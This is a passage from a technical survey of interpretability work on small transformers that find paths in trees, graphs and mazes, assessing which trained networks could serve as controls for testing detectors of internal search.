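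A single label for the whole network would therefore be wrong on some problems. A researcher testing a detector should record the distance from the current vertex to the goal for every problem and score the problems with short distances separately. These short problems are good positive controls under the wide definition, at least for prompts in backward order. Under the narrow definition they are difficult negative controls, because a detector could easily mistake following the graph for several steps towards a goal for comparing routes.

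A graph with several routes back from the goal would be a better test of narrow search. Sheshadri and colleagues trained a second network on strongly connected graphs, in which every vertex can reach every other. Some heads in its first three layers seemed to climb from the goal as in the tree network, while others seemed to look ahead along the edges as well. But the evidence is attention patterns, which can't show whether the network tracks several routes and chooses between them.

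### Learning the same climb in writing

The tree network needs several layers because it has to finish the climb before it can write the first vertex after the root. Writing the path from the goal upwards removes this need, as it does on star graphs. Maltoni and Ferrara tried both directions with a two-layer network without MLPs. It reached 99.7% accuracy after two passes through the data when it wrote the path from the leaf to the root, but only 54% after 50 passes when it wrote the path from the root to the leaf.

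*Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single layer is enough if the transformer writes out its steps. For the path from the goal to the root, it needs only one attention head, which finds the current vertex's parent at each step. For the path from the root to the goal, it needs two heads. The transformer first writes the path from the goal to the root and then writes it in reverse, so a path of m edges takes 2m written steps. In the example with goal 9, it would go up through 5, 2 and 8 to 4, and then back down through 8, 2 and 5 to 9. One head finds the next vertex, and the other keeps track of the direction and switches it at the root.

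The paper also shows that ordinary gradient descent finds this solution, starting with all trainable weights at zero. In the harder, two-head case, the number of training updates needed to bring the loss below ε grows roughly as 1/ε^(3/2). The trained transformer also works on trees of other shapes and sizes, provided their vertex names come from the same set. In an experiment, the researchers trained it on perfect binary trees, in which every vertex above the bottom level has two children, and the test loss still went to zero on 1,024 trees whose vertices had between zero and three children.

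The task in the proof is easier in some ways. The training trees are all perfect binary trees of the same depth, and the vectors for different vertices are exactly perpendicular. Each edge also arrives as a single token that already contains both of its ends, so the transformer doesn't have to combine them, as the first layer does in Brinkmann and colleagues' network. The proof therefore doesn't explain how that network learned to climb within one forward pass.

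However, the two networks make a useful pair for testing detectors. Both find paths in trees by stepping back from the goal, but one takes up to five steps in a single forward pass, while the other takes one step per pass and outputs the result. A detector meant to find multi-step computation within a forward pass should flag only the first. If it flags both, it may be responding to something they share, either the task or the lookup of single edges.

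## The graph-search network: merging sets of reachable vertices

Unlike trees, balanced graphs can have several routes back from the goal. Saparov and colleagues trained a six-layer network on these graphs, and it finds the right first move in a single forward pass, even at a lookahead of 20. If it followed one edge per layer, it would run out of layers after six edges. They propose that the network instead works out, for all vertices at once, which other vertices each can reach. They also developed a method for checking this on individual problems.

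### Doubling the reach with each layer

The proposed algorithm is called exponential path merging. For each vertex in the prompt, the network stores a set of vertices reachable from it, which at first contains only the vertex itself. In every layer, the attention head copies the set of another vertex, ideally one at the outer edge of the current set, and merges the two sets.

In their example, a chain of nine vertices (1→2→3→…→9), the set for vertex 1 includes vertex 9, eight edges away, after four layers. The last column shows how far a climb from the goal would get if it used the first layer for copying, as the tree network does.

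| After layer | Set copied into vertex 1 | Set for vertex 1 | Climb from 9 has reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {2}, from vertex 2 | 1 and 2 | 9 |
| 2 | {2, 3}, from vertex 2 | 1 to 3 | 8 |
| 3 | {3, 4, 5}, from vertex 3 | 1 to 5 | 7 |
| 4 | {5, 6, 7, 8, 9}, from vertex 5 | 1 to 9 | 6 |

By layer 4, the set for vertex 1 contains vertex 5, whose own set already includes 6, 7, 8 and 9, so a single copy adds four vertices. This works only because the network builds the sets for all the vertices in parallel. The climb takes place at a single position and needs nine layers to get from vertex 9 to vertex 1. Path merging covers up to 2^(ℓ−1) edges in ℓ layers, while climbing covers ℓ − 1. With six layers, merging covers up to 32 edges and climbing covers 5.

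The six-layer construction in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* also doubles its reach, but some of its layers serve other purposes, so its lookahead is only 9. The trained network solved 97% of problems at a lookahead of 20, so it must use its layers more efficiently.

Path merging doesn't look much like textbook search. No frontier spreads out from the start, and the network builds sets even for vertices irrelevant to the problem. In principle, the computation doesn't depend on the goal until the network selects a move. A detector that looks for a computation centred on the start or the goal could miss most of path merging.

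The sets also don't directly give the next move. If vertex 1's set contains vertex 9, the network still has to work out which of vertex 1's neighbours to move to. It could select a neighbour whose set contains the goal, but Saparov and colleagues don't explain how it performs this last step.

The algorithm can also run in reverse, with each set holding the vertices from which a given vertex can be reached. The network trained on all lookaheads seems to work this way. On 100 problems with a lookahead of 9, most vertices on the path copied from the vertex one step nearer the start in layers 1 and 2, two steps nearer in layer 3 and four steps nearer in layer 4. These are the same distances as in the table, in the opposite direction. A second network, trained only on lookaheads up to 12, seemed to work backward in layers 1 and 4 and forward in layers 2 and 3. The team suspects that the direction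 depends on the random initial weights, but the two networks also had different training data, which could explain the difference instead.

A token's set may be able to more than double in each layer. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* that, after ℓ layers, the token with the most information holds between 2^(ℓ−1) + 1 and 3^(ℓ−1) + 1 elements of a chain, or 9 to 28 for four layers. Reaching the higher figure requires a token to extend its set at both ends in the same layer. In ordinary language models, where information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, this depends on the order in which the prompt lists the links.

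The network that Ye and colleagues analysed also triples its reach. If each vertex's set reaches r edges from it, two vertices up to 2r edges apart have overlapping sets, so attention can match them. Copying the other vertex's whole set then extends the reach by as many as r more edges, for a total of 3r.

### Reconstructing the computation

Instead of starting from a hypothesis, as causal scrubbing does, Saparov and colleagues reconstruct what the network does on one problem at a time, and only then check whether the result looks like path merging. The basic unit is an attention operation, in which one position (the receiver) takes in information from another (the sender) in a given layer. The method has five steps:

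1. Run the network on the problem. Record its activations, its attention weights (how strongly each position draws on every other) and the score it gives each possible answer.
2. In the last layer, take the attention weights at the final position, where the answer comes out. Change each weight to zero, and separately to the largest value in its row. If either change lowers the score of the network's answer by more than α = 0.4, mark the operation as important.
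3. Make the same changes in all the earlier layers. Mark an operation as important if this lowers the answer's score by more than α, or changes the logarithm of an important last-layer weight by more than √d/κ₁. Here d is the width of the network's vectors and κ₁ = 20.
4. Find out which features of the input each important operation depends on. To do this, replace one vertex's name with an unused name, or blank out one position's label, and recompute how well the sender and receiver match. Alter only one side of the match at a time. A change of more than √d/κ₂ in the expected direction, with κ₂ = 10, counts as dependence.
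5. Assemble the operations into a computation graph, starting from the first layer. Each position begins with only its own token and place in the prompt. An operation enters the graph if the sender and receiver already contain the features it depends on, and the receiver then gains those features. At the end, remove every operation that has no route to the output.

The method raises a weight in steps 2 and 3 because the team found layers where a position attended strongly to every other position except one, and the information came from that exception. Its weight was already small, so setting it to zero would not have revealed the source of the information. When no operation in the last layer passes the threshold, the method keeps those with the largest effect.

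Step 4 holds the attention weights of earlier layers fixed so that the test measures only the target layer. This makes the result easier to interpret but also puts the network in a state that no real prompt would produce. The circularity problem therefore applies to any detector that relies on patching.

The method needs Ln²mF forward passes, where L is the number of layers, n the number of tokens in the prompt, m the number of problems and F the number of features to alter. With six layers and 128 tokens, Ln² is 98,304 for a single problem, before multiplying by F. F also grows with prompt length, because every position counts as a feature, so a prompt ten times as long would need roughly a thousand times as many passes. The team applied the method only to its smaller networks.

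### What the method found

The team analyzed each network on 2,000 problems that were not in its training data: 100 naive graphs, plus 100 balanced graphs at each lookahead from 1 to 19. They kept only the attention operations that merged two sets or copied from a vertex reachable from the start or the goal. They called a problem "explained" by path merging if an unbroken series of merges, running from the first layer to the final position in the last layer, carried every vertex on the correct path.

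The results cover three trained networks and a control network with random weights. They don't include the network trained on star graphs. The table lists the explained share next to each network's accuracy, which the team measured separately.

| Network | Lookahead 5: correct / explained | Lookahead 12: correct / explained | Lookahead 17: correct / explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on balanced graphs | 100% / 98% | 99% / 97% | 98% / 94% |
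| Trained on balanced graphs, lookahead up to 12 | 100% / 98% | 100% / 99% | 53% / 87% |
| Trained on naive graphs | 26% / 88% | 40% / 59% | 52% / 55% |
| Untrained | not reported / 0% | not reported / 0% | not reported / 0% |

For the network trained on all lookaheads, path merging explained 92% to 99% of problems at each lookahead and 97% of the naive graphs. For the untrained network, it explained 5% of problems at lookahead 1, none at other lookaheads, and 5% of the naive graphs. So the method doesn't find path merging in every set of weights. But an untrained network is an easy negative control. A trained network known to rely on a heuristic would have been a harder test, and the team didn't include one.

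The method also appears to find path merging in problems that the other two trained networks answer incorrectly. At a lookahead of 17, a graph of 41 vertices has room for only one wrong branch of that length, so a network that guesses between the branches is right about half the time. The network trained on lookaheads up to 12 did no better than this, yet the method found path merging in 87% of the problems. If the two samples are comparable, at least a third of the problems had both a complete series of merges and a wrong answer. For the network trained on naive graphs, the same calculation gives at least 62% at a lookahead of 5.

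Saparov and colleagues don't discuss this mismatch. The information about the path may reach the final position without the network turning it into the right move. Or the method may detect path merging too readily, since it shows only that an operation depends on certain vertex names, not that the network has stored a correct set of reachable vertices. Either way, finding path merging on a problem doesn't show that the network used it to solve the problem. Anyone who uses these results as ground truth should separate the problems the network got wrong from the rest.

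The network also solved some problems that path merging didn't explain. At a lookahead of 1, the network trained on lookaheads up to 12 was right every time, but path merging explained only 76% of the problems. The goal is right next to the start in these problems, so the network may be using a simpler strategy. The method may also have missed some merges.

The explained share is weak evidence for doubling in particular, because an operation counts as a merge whatever the size of the sets. One step of an ordinary climb, which adds a single edge, would probably count too. The copying distances of one, one, two and four steps are better evidence, as is the network's accuracy at lookaheads too long for six layers of climbing to cover.

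### Why many merges fall short

A merge is maximal if it joins the largest sets available at that layer. Suppose the set for vertex 1 is {1, 2}. Copying {2, 3} from vertex 2 is a maximal merge if that is the largest set stored for vertex 2. Copying from another position where vertex 2's set is still {2} adds nothing. In the network trained on all lookaheads, 69% to 86% of merges were maximal, depending on the test problems, compared with 65% to 80% in the network trained on lookaheads up to 12 and 15% to 63% in the one trained on naive graphs.

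Training does not reward the network for merging more efficiently. Six layers of perfect doubling would cover 32 edges, but no problem on these graphs has a lookahead above 20, so the network can waste some merges and still answer correctly. *Understanding the Language Model to Solve the Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Problem* (2024) describes a four-layer network that also does less than its depth allows. It solves four-step problems by doing two steps in parallel in its second layer, although the analysis by Tian and colleagues implies that four layers are enough for at least seven steps.

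Saparov and colleagues use this to explain why the network trained on lookaheads up to 12 fails on longer ones. In a made-up example, suppose a network's sets extend 1, 2, 4, 8 and then 12 edges after successive layers. The fifth layer adds only four edges because it always copies from a vertex four steps away, even when it could copy from one eight steps away. If the last layer only reads out the answer, the network solves every training problem but can't solve one with a lookahead of 17.

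Accuracy fell gradually, from 96% at a lookahead of 14 to 84% at 15, 67% at 16 and 53% at 17, which fits this explanation fairly well if the merges reach further on some graphs than on others. But at a lookahead of 17 the method found no gaps in the series of merges in 87% of the problems, and it should find gaps if the sets stop short of the goal. The share of maximal merges also wasn't lower on the problems the network failed. It was 74% at a lookahead of 12 and 80% at 17. Wasted merges are still a plausible cause, but nobody has tested this directly, for example by measuring how far the sets extend after each layer on problems the network gets wrong.

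### Room for a heuristic

The method checks for path merging, and the team discarded every operation that didn't fit. An attention operation that helped to count a vertex's edges, for instance, would not appear in the results. Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that the network may use other algorithms or heuristics alongside path merging on some problems.

Ye and colleagues show that such a mixture can occur. They prove that the weights of their simplified transformer split into two parts if relabelling the vertices makes no difference to the network. One part follows connections through the graph, and the other predicts connectivity from how many edges the vertices have. In a one-layer network trained on eight-vertex graphs, both parts grew at first, and then the part that follows connections became dominant. This clean split lets researchers measure how much of each part a network contains,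 which the reconstruction method can't do.

The network trained on all lookaheads probably doesn't rely on a heuristic for many of the hard problems, because it was at least 96% accurate on naive, star and balanced graphs at every lookahead, and no known shortcut works on all of them. It could still rely on one for many of the easy problems. One could test this by keeping only the merges that the method identified, replacing everything else with activations from other graphs, and measuring the remaining accuracy. The team didn't run this test.

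It is also uncertain whether the network meets the narrow definition of search, though it is a good positive control under the wide one. Path merging as described would provide the information that narrow search requires, because it builds sets for the wrong branches too. But the test for an explained problem covers only vertices on the correct path, so it doesn't show whether the network built sets for the wrong branches or used them when it chose a move. The network is therefore a promising but unestablished positive control for narrow search.

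### A simplified transformer

The team also simplified the transformer to make it easier to analyse. Each layer has a single attention head, so there is only one attention pattern per layer to explain. Every vertex name and every position in the prompt has its own coordinates in the input, so researchers can easily change one without affecting the others. Information can flow in both directions along the prompt. The team also trained networks with a more standard design, but didn't check whether those merge paths too.

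Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, provide some evidence that doubling also occurs in more ordinary transformers. They trained networks in the style of GPT-2, with four heads per layer and the usual one-way flow of information, on a task called k-hop induction. In a one-hop problem, the network must find the letter that followed the previous occurrence of the current letter. In the string *b a e b c a b e b d e a*, the last letter is *a*, and the previous *a* is followed by *b*, so the answer is *b*. A two-hop problem repeats the step from that *b*. The *b* before it is followed by *c*, so the answer is *c*.

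Each extra layer roughly doubled the number of hops the networks could handle. Four layers were enough for four hops, five for eight and six for sixteen. Sanford and colleagues also prove that ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers are enough for k hops. In a six-layer network, selected heads in layers 2 to 6 attended 1, 1, 2, 3 and 8 hops back on one example. The proof's construction uses 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, so this network seems to double imperfectly too. The researchers call this example inconclusive, but they found similar patterns across ten inputs. In a four-layer network given sixteen-hop problems, which were too hard for it, the deeper heads no longer matched any particular number of hops.

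That makes their measure more discriminating in one respect than the reconstruction method, which still found path merging in networks that had started to guess. But it relies on attention patterns alone. The task also has only one chain to follow, so the result supports the claim that trained transformers can double their reach but does not show how they choose between branches.

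## Maze-solving networks: an internal map and the open question of search

The AI Safety Camp team began training transformers on mazes in 2023 to find out whether the networks would memorise, use heuristics or search. Researchers have since learned a good deal about how these networks store a maze, but still don't know how the networks use the stored maze to produce a route.

### What the networks read and write

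The mazes come from maze-dataset, a Python library described in *A Configurable Library for Generating and Manipulating Maze Datasets* (Ivanitskiy, Shah and colleagues, 2023). The library can generate a maze by randomised depth-first search. The algorithm starts in one cell, repeatedly opens a wall to a random unvisited neighbour, and backtracks when no unvisited neighbour is left. The resulting maze is a tree, with exactly one path between any two cells. Other settings open extra walls at random, which creates loops.

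Each cell has its own token, such as (1,3) for row 1 and column 3, counting from zero. The prompt lists the open connections in random order, each followed by a semicolon, and then gives the start and the target. The network writes the path cell by cell. The prompt represents walls only by leaving those connections out of the list.

Ivanitskiy, Sandoval and colleagues (2025), in *maze-dataset*, give an example with 25 cells and 24 connections. The start is (1,3) and the target is (2,3), the cell directly below it, but a wall separates them. The only route has 15 steps, which the grid below numbers in order (a dash marks a cell off the route):

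| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | – | – | 2 | 1 | – |
| Row 1 | – | – | 3 | start | – |
| Row 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 15 (target) | 14 |
| Row 3 | 7 | – | – | – | 13 |
| Row 4 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |

The route passes three forks, at (1,3), (0,2) and (2,2), where the wrong branches are two, four and two steps deep, so no decision has a lookahead above 4. Long routes in such mazes can require much less search than their length suggests.

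### Reading the maze from one token

*Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, 2023) compares two networks. The smaller, "hallway", has six layers and 1.2 million parameters and was trained on mazes without forks, where only the first move requires a decision. The larger, "jirpy", has 12 layers and 9.6 million parameters and was trained on mazes with forks.

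The team trained linear probes on the activations at the last token of the prompt, a marker that opens the path. Each cell had four probes, one for each direction, and a probe predicted a wall if

R · p > 0.5

where R is the list of activations and p is the probe's learned direction. In jirpy, the probes worked best at layer 2, where they could reconstruct nearly the whole maze from this single token. Hallway had no clear map of this kind.

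A baseline for these accuracies on a 6×6 maze without loops is 65%, the score from answering "wall" along the outer boundary and "open" everywhere else without looking at the maze. Probes on the networks that solved mazes poorly never exceeded 80%, not very far above this baseline, while probes on several of the best networks exceeded 90%. Some networks solved mazes well even though the probes could not find a map in them.

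Jirpy's map became more accurate during the same stretches of training in which its maze-solving improved most. But its behaviour suggests it doesn't always follow the map. On 6×6 mazes, it reached the target 99.2% of the time and wrote the correct path 82.4% of the time. On 7×7 mazes, which were more densely connected than those in its training data, it still reached the target 98.4% of the time, but only 29.3% of its paths were correct, and in most of these mazes it reached the target by going through walls.

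A tendency to head for the target regardless of walls would explain this. The networks have the information for such a rule, because training placed the vectors for nearby cells close together. But they may use it only when their usual method fails, so the errors on large mazes don't show how jirpy solves smaller ones.

The team also found what they called an adjacency head in hallway, an attention head that mostly attends to cells one open step from the current position. It could help the network avoid walls, but choosing a legal next cell is much easier than choosing the right one at a fork.

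The 2023 paper reports no interventions and describes its evidence for a causal role as "suggestive but incomplete". Later attempts to change the network's route by editing activations along the probes' directions failed. A follow-up paper proposes an explanation based on a different way of finding directions in the activations.

### Finding the connections with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites another network's activations as a combination of a few features chosen from a large set. In the usual design, it turns the activations x into feature values f, and then turns those back into an approximation x̂ of the original:

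f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁), x̂ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ|

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second pushes most feature values to zero. A network may store more features than it has dimensions, so that each feature is spread over many activations and overlaps with others. Researchers hope the autoencoder will separate these features. Unlike a probe, it doesn't require them to specify in advance what to look for.

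In late 2024, *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, by Spies, Edwards and colleagues, applied this method to two six-layer networks named Stan and Terry. Both networks trained on mazes without loops inside a 7×7 lattice. Stan solved 96.6% of them and Terry solved 94.3%. Stan learned a separate vector for each position in the prompt, while Terry used rotary encoding, which represents how far apart two tokens are.

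The researchers first looked at attention. Each connection occupies four tokens: a cell, a connector, another cell and a semicolon. In the first layer, heads at the semicolons attend one and three positions back, to the two cells, and so gather the whole connection at the semicolon. In Stan, one head attends to cells whose row and column add up to an even number, and two others attend to cells whose sum is odd. Every connection has one cell of each kind, because moving to a neighbouring cell changes the sum by one.

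The autoencoders, trained on the activations after this layer, provided further evidence. On average, only about 21 features were active at a time in Terry and 28 in Stan. To find the features that represented connections, the researchers trained decision trees to predict from the features at a semicolon whether that semicolon followed a particular connection. Terry had a single feature for each connection, while Stan used one specific to the connection and another that appeared for all of them.

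In Stan, the features closely matched what the attention heads write, although the researchers had to correct for the shared feature and chose the size of the correction to maximise the match. A patching test that did not depend on this choice replaced a head's output with its average over mazes that lacked the connection. This changed the features that the head should help create. In Terry, the heads' roles were harder to separate.

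The shared feature is also their explanation for the earlier failures. A probe finds one direction per connection, so in a network like Stan, an edit along that direction would also disturb the shared feature. That explanation is plausible but untested. The edit's location could also matter, because the 2023 probes read the last token of the prompt, while these features are at the semicolons. If later layers read directly from the semicolons, editing a summary elsewhere wouldn't change the maze they use.

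### Changing the map

To add a connection, Spies and colleagues set its feature to its highest value in a small set of examples. They did this at every semicolon, because a connection missing from the prompt has no semicolon of its own. To remove a connection, they set its feature to zero. They tried this on 200 mazes per connection and counted an edit as successful if the network's path fitted the edited maze.

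| Network | Position encoding | Adding a connection | Removing a connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stan | Learned for each position | Worked in 35% of cases | Never worked |
| Terry | Rotary | Worked more often than removal | Worked less often than addition |

The evidence that adding a connection is easier than removing one comes from Terry, because Stan's failures at removal are uninformative. Removing a connection from a tree cuts it in two, so the test has to start from a maze with an extra connection. That makes the prompt longer than any in Stan's training data, and Stan failed on such prompts even before the edit. Of the networks the team trained, only those with rotary encoding could handle longer prompts.

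Spies and colleagues suggest that the network relies more on signs of a connection than on signs of its absence. Alternatively, the removal may have been incomplete, because the edit erased the connection at the semicolons but left the two cell tokens in the prompt, from which later layers might still recover it.

Stan couldn't solve mazes with an extra connection when the prompt listed it, but its 35% result shows that it could sometimes use one that the researchers switched on internally. Its route-finding was therefore somewhat more general than its ability to read prompts, and a test based only on prompts would have missed this.

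### A map and a search over it

Researchers often call an internal representation a world model if it reflects the structure of the task and the network acts on it. The edits are good evidence that these networks have one. Search is a process that uses such a map to find a route, but other processes could use the same map. A network could work backward from the target, merge sets of reachable cells, or step to whichever open neighbour is closest to the target in a straight line.

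The last of these is a heuristic, but it uses the map to tell which neighbours are open, so editing the map can change its route. In the 5×5 example, opening the wall between the start and the target would make even this rule take the new shortcut.

A more distant edit would be a better test of search. Opening the wall between (3,3) and (4,3) shortens the remaining route at (2,2) from 11 steps to 7. A network that searches for the shortest path should now turn to (3,2) instead of (2,1), although the new opening is still two steps further on. The edit also creates a loop, so there are two routes to compare, which never happens in the training mazes. Success rates sorted by the distance between the edit and the first changed move would be much better evidence about search than the pooled rates.

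A map can develop even when the task doesn't require search. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and Spens (2025) trained GPT-2 models on grids. The model trained only to predict the next step of random walks, with no goal to reach, developed a robust map. Models trained to produce shortest paths relied on the directions given in their input instead.

*From Memories to Maps* (2025) tests whether a transformer plans its path in open grids and tree-shaped mazes. The test blocks attention from the position that chooses the action to any token containing a given cell on the route. If the network planned its path through those cells, this should hurt its performance. The paper concludes that the network does not rely on path planning in either task. However, the test could miss planning because other tokens could have picked up the same information in earlier layers, as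 the register tokens do in the tree network.

### Has anyone found the process?

Neither of the two main maze papers identifies the algorithm that chooses the route. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* objects that the 2023 paper and similar work on mazes and board games describe what networks represent but not the algorithm they learned.

One candidate is dead-end filling, which *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) explains clearly. A cell with only one open neighbour can't be on the route unless it is the start or the target, because a path that entered it would have to turn back. Removing it may turn its neighbour into a new dead end. On the 5×5 example, the method takes four rounds:

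| Round | Cells removed | Cells left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0,4), (1,1), (3,1), (3,3) | 21 |
| 2 | (1,4), (1,0), (3,2) | 18 |
| 3 | (0,0) | 17 |
| 4 | (0,1) | 16 |

The 16 remaining cells are the route. A transformer could remove all the dead ends of one round in parallel, so four rounds might fit into a few layers. The method works through the maze's cells to find a route, so it is search in the general sense. But it fits neither the wide nor the narrow definition well, because it never moves towards the target or compares routes. It also doesn't work properly in mazes with loops, because a loop has no dead end to start from.

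*On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2024) presents evidence that a recurrent network had approximately learned a form of dead-end filling. This seems to be the closest anyone has come to recovering the process a network uses to solve mazes, but that network takes mazes as images and applies the same layers repeatedly, so Stan, Terry and jirpy could work quite differently.

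A network's outputs alone are a poor guide to whether it searches. *TACIT* (2026) describes a transformer that draws solutions to image-based mazes over a series of steps. In all 20 samples, the beginning, middle and end of the path appeared at the same step, which the paper presents as decisive evidence against sequential search. But the network has eight blocks of layers and could work through the maze inside them before drawing anything. Dead-end filling, which blocks off dead ends until only the solution remains, would also reveal the whole path at once.

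*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) applies probes, sparse autoencoders and patching to a larger model, a recurrent transformer with 27 million parameters that solves 30×30 mazes. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) reports that the same kind of model is more accurate when researchers also use its answers to copies of a maze with the start and target swapped. Swapping them doesn't change the solutions, so the model evidently doesn't always treat the two versions alike.

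### Using a network without a label

UnSearch, the successor to the original team, believes that solving mazes robustly requires some kind of internal search. But its paper *Understanding Search and Goal Representations in Transformers* leaves open whether such a process exists. Until that is settled, a maze network can't serve as a positive or negative control. Labeling it based on high accuracy or a readable map would only give high scores to detectors that make the same assumption.

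The maze networks can still help researchers build search detectors. Any detector that reconstructs a search must first find the network's representation of the maze, and researchers know roughly where these networks represent the maze's connections and how to change those representations. They can test whether a method finds them, and whether it mistakes a direction that a probe can read for one that the network uses.

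Editing the internal map also allows a test that isn't possible with most pathfinding networks. Researchers can leave the prompt unchanged, switch on a connection in the map, and check whether the detector's reconstructed route changes along with the network's path. If only the path changes, the detector is probably relying on the prompt. The test works only on mazes where the edit succeeds, which is about a third of them for Stan.

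The networks could also be used for a blind trial, in which a researcher records a detector's results for Terry, including the predicted moves after distant edits, before anyone works out the algorithm. Mazes with loops would make the trial harder. *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction* (2024) uses a set in which 30–50% of the cells are walls and many routes lead to the target, so a solver can't succeed just by removing dead ends. The team's list of next steps includes giving a maze network a different goal, which other researchers have tried with an image-based agent that seeks cheese.

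## Networks that find paths by distance in an embedding

On a grid, a network can move towards the target by comparing row and column numbers. Some networks do something similar on graphs without rows or columns by learning an embedding for each vertex or edge. An embedding is a list of numbers that acts as a position in space, and vertices or edges joined by a short path end up close together. To find a path, the network moves greedily, always to the neighbour whose embedding is closest to the goal's. Whether this counts as search is debatable, because the network hasn't memorised the answer but doesn't follow routes through the graph to find it either.

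### An early example

Khona, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Understanding of Stepwise Inference in Transformers*, trained small transformers to write paths through a single memorised graph. They reduced the network to one attention head and found that it attended mostly to the goal and the current vertex. This suggested a simple rule for the next vertex:

next = argmaxₓ e(x) · (v_goal + v_current)

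Here e(x) is the embedding of vertex x, and the two v's are the vectors that the head reads from the goal and the current vertex. The product of e(x) and v_goal tends to be larger when x is closer to the goal.

On 500 pairs of vertices absent from the training data, the rule was right 99.8% of the time and the network 99.6%. The two gave identical paths for more than 75% of the pairs. This is fairly strong evidence that the rule describes the network, because such a graph often has several valid paths between two vertices.

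### Coordinates for a new graph

With a memorised graph, the network can learn the coordinates during training. Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Journey*, report a similar method in networks that receive a new graph in every prompt. They used connected, undirected graphs of 3 to 10 vertices and asked for a shortest path. None of the test graphs appeared in the training set, and the team renamed the vertices and shuffled the edges each time. Two-layer transformers learned the task with 99.42% accuracy, but one-layer transformers couldn't learn it.

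The prompt has a marker token after every edge. After the first layer, the activations at these markers seem to place the edges in a space where edges that are near each other in the graph are close together. The team compared this space with a standard mathematical embedding of the line graph, which has one vertex for each edge of the original graph and joins two vertices if their edges share an endpoint.

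Without its arrows, the six-vertex graph from the first section has the edges A–B, A–C, B–D, C–D, C–E and E–F. Its line graph has one vertex for each of these six edges. It joins A–B to A–C, because both contain A, but not to E–F.

The coordinates come from the normalised Laplacian of the line graph, a matrix with the entries

- 1 on the diagonal
- −1/√(dᵢdⱼ) where the line graph joins i and j, which have dᵢ and dⱼ neighbours
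- 0 everywhere else

An eigenvector of a matrix is a list of numbers that the matrix only rescales, by a factor called the eigenvalue. The smallest eigenvalue here is always zero and its eigenvector isn't useful. The eigenvector with the next smallest eigenvalue, the Fiedler vector, tends to give similar numbers to well-connected neighbours. For the example it is:

| Edge | A–B | B–D | A–C | C–D | C–E | E–F |
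|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.52 | −0.55 |

Cohen and colleagues turned this into an algorithm, Spectral Line Navigation. At each step, it compares the edges at the current vertex with the edges at the goal and follows the current vertex's edge that is closest to any edge at the goal. From A to F, the candidates are A–B and A–C, and the only edge at the goal is E–F. A–B is about 1.0 away from E–F and A–C is about 0.6 away, so the algorithm moves to C. There, C–E is 0.03 away from E–F, so it moves to E and then to F. If the goal were B, it would choose A–B immediately, unlike the edge-counting rule.

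### How well the algorithm describes the network

In the second layer, some heads attend to edges at the current vertex and others to edges at the goal, which fits this account. In the four-head network, these heads attended to those edges about 25 times as strongly as to others, but in the two-head network only two to three times as strongly.

The network's distances between edges also closely matched the mathematical ones, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.93. But that figure uses network distances averaged over 100 reshuffled copies of each graph. On a single prompt the match can't be perfect, because the marker after an early edge can't take later edges into account.

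The extracted algorithm found a shortest path in 99.32% of the test problems, close to the network's 99.42%. But breadth-first search would score 100%, so similar accuracy at this level hardly distinguishes one method from another. The algorithm needed only the Fiedler vector for about 80% of the graphs. For the rest, the team used more eigenvectors and seems to have chosen the number for each graph by checking when the algorithm succeeded, which the network can't do because it doesn't have the answer.

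Longer paths were not always harder for the network, but it often failed when other routes were only slightly longer than the shortest one. One would expect these errors if it relied on approximate distances.

Cohen and colleagues also predicted that the network's width must exceed the number of edges in the graph, which is at most 45. Networks of width 64 learned the task, but networks of width 32 learned it only when the graphs had 25 edges or fewer. The results matched this prediction, but other algorithms that keep every edge separate might need the same width. The paper reports no test of whether moving an edge in the embedding changes the path, so Spectral Line Navigation is a plausible but not yet established account of the network.

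### Geometry in a memorised star

The memorised stars that Noroozizadeh and colleagues used are a stricter test than the experiments by Khona and colleagues, in which test paths could share stretches with training paths and varied path lengths gave the model easier problems to learn from. A star's arms are separate and equally long, which rules out both kinds of help.

In the hardest version, the networks learned every edge in both directions but trained on naming only the first vertex after the start, and only for 75% of the arms. They still did far better on the remaining arms than guessing, which is right 0.01% of the time on a star with 10,000 arms. The same architecture fails even on small stars when the stars are listed in the prompt.

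The paper contrasts two ways to store a graph in the weights. An associative memory is a table of edges, which scores a pair of vertices by

score(u, v) = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v)

The embeddings Φ are arbitrary labels, and the matrix W records which vertices have an edge between them. To get from the end of an arm to its first vertex, the network has to look up one edge after another. A geometric memory uses

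score(u, v) = Φ(u) · Φ(v)

and the embeddings themselves reflect the graph, including relations between vertices that never appeared together in training, so finding the first vertex can take a single step.

Several results favour the geometric account:

- The embeddings of an arm's first and last vertices were closer to each other than to those of other arms, even on arms without pathfinding practice.
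- This pattern also appeared in networks trained only on single edges. With further training, these networks could name the first vertex on unseen arms, though their accuracy soon fell again.
- A network with frozen random embeddings didn't learn pathfinding in 50,000 passes through the data.
- Networks trained on whole paths learned the vertices in no particular order. If they traced back from the goal, they would probably learn the vertices nearest the goal first.

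This evidence is good but indirect. The networks had 12 layers, so they could have used a chain of lookups instead, and nobody moved a vertex's embedding to see whether the answer changed. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) reports causal interventions on a related kind of storage, but in a one-layer transformer that recalls single facts.

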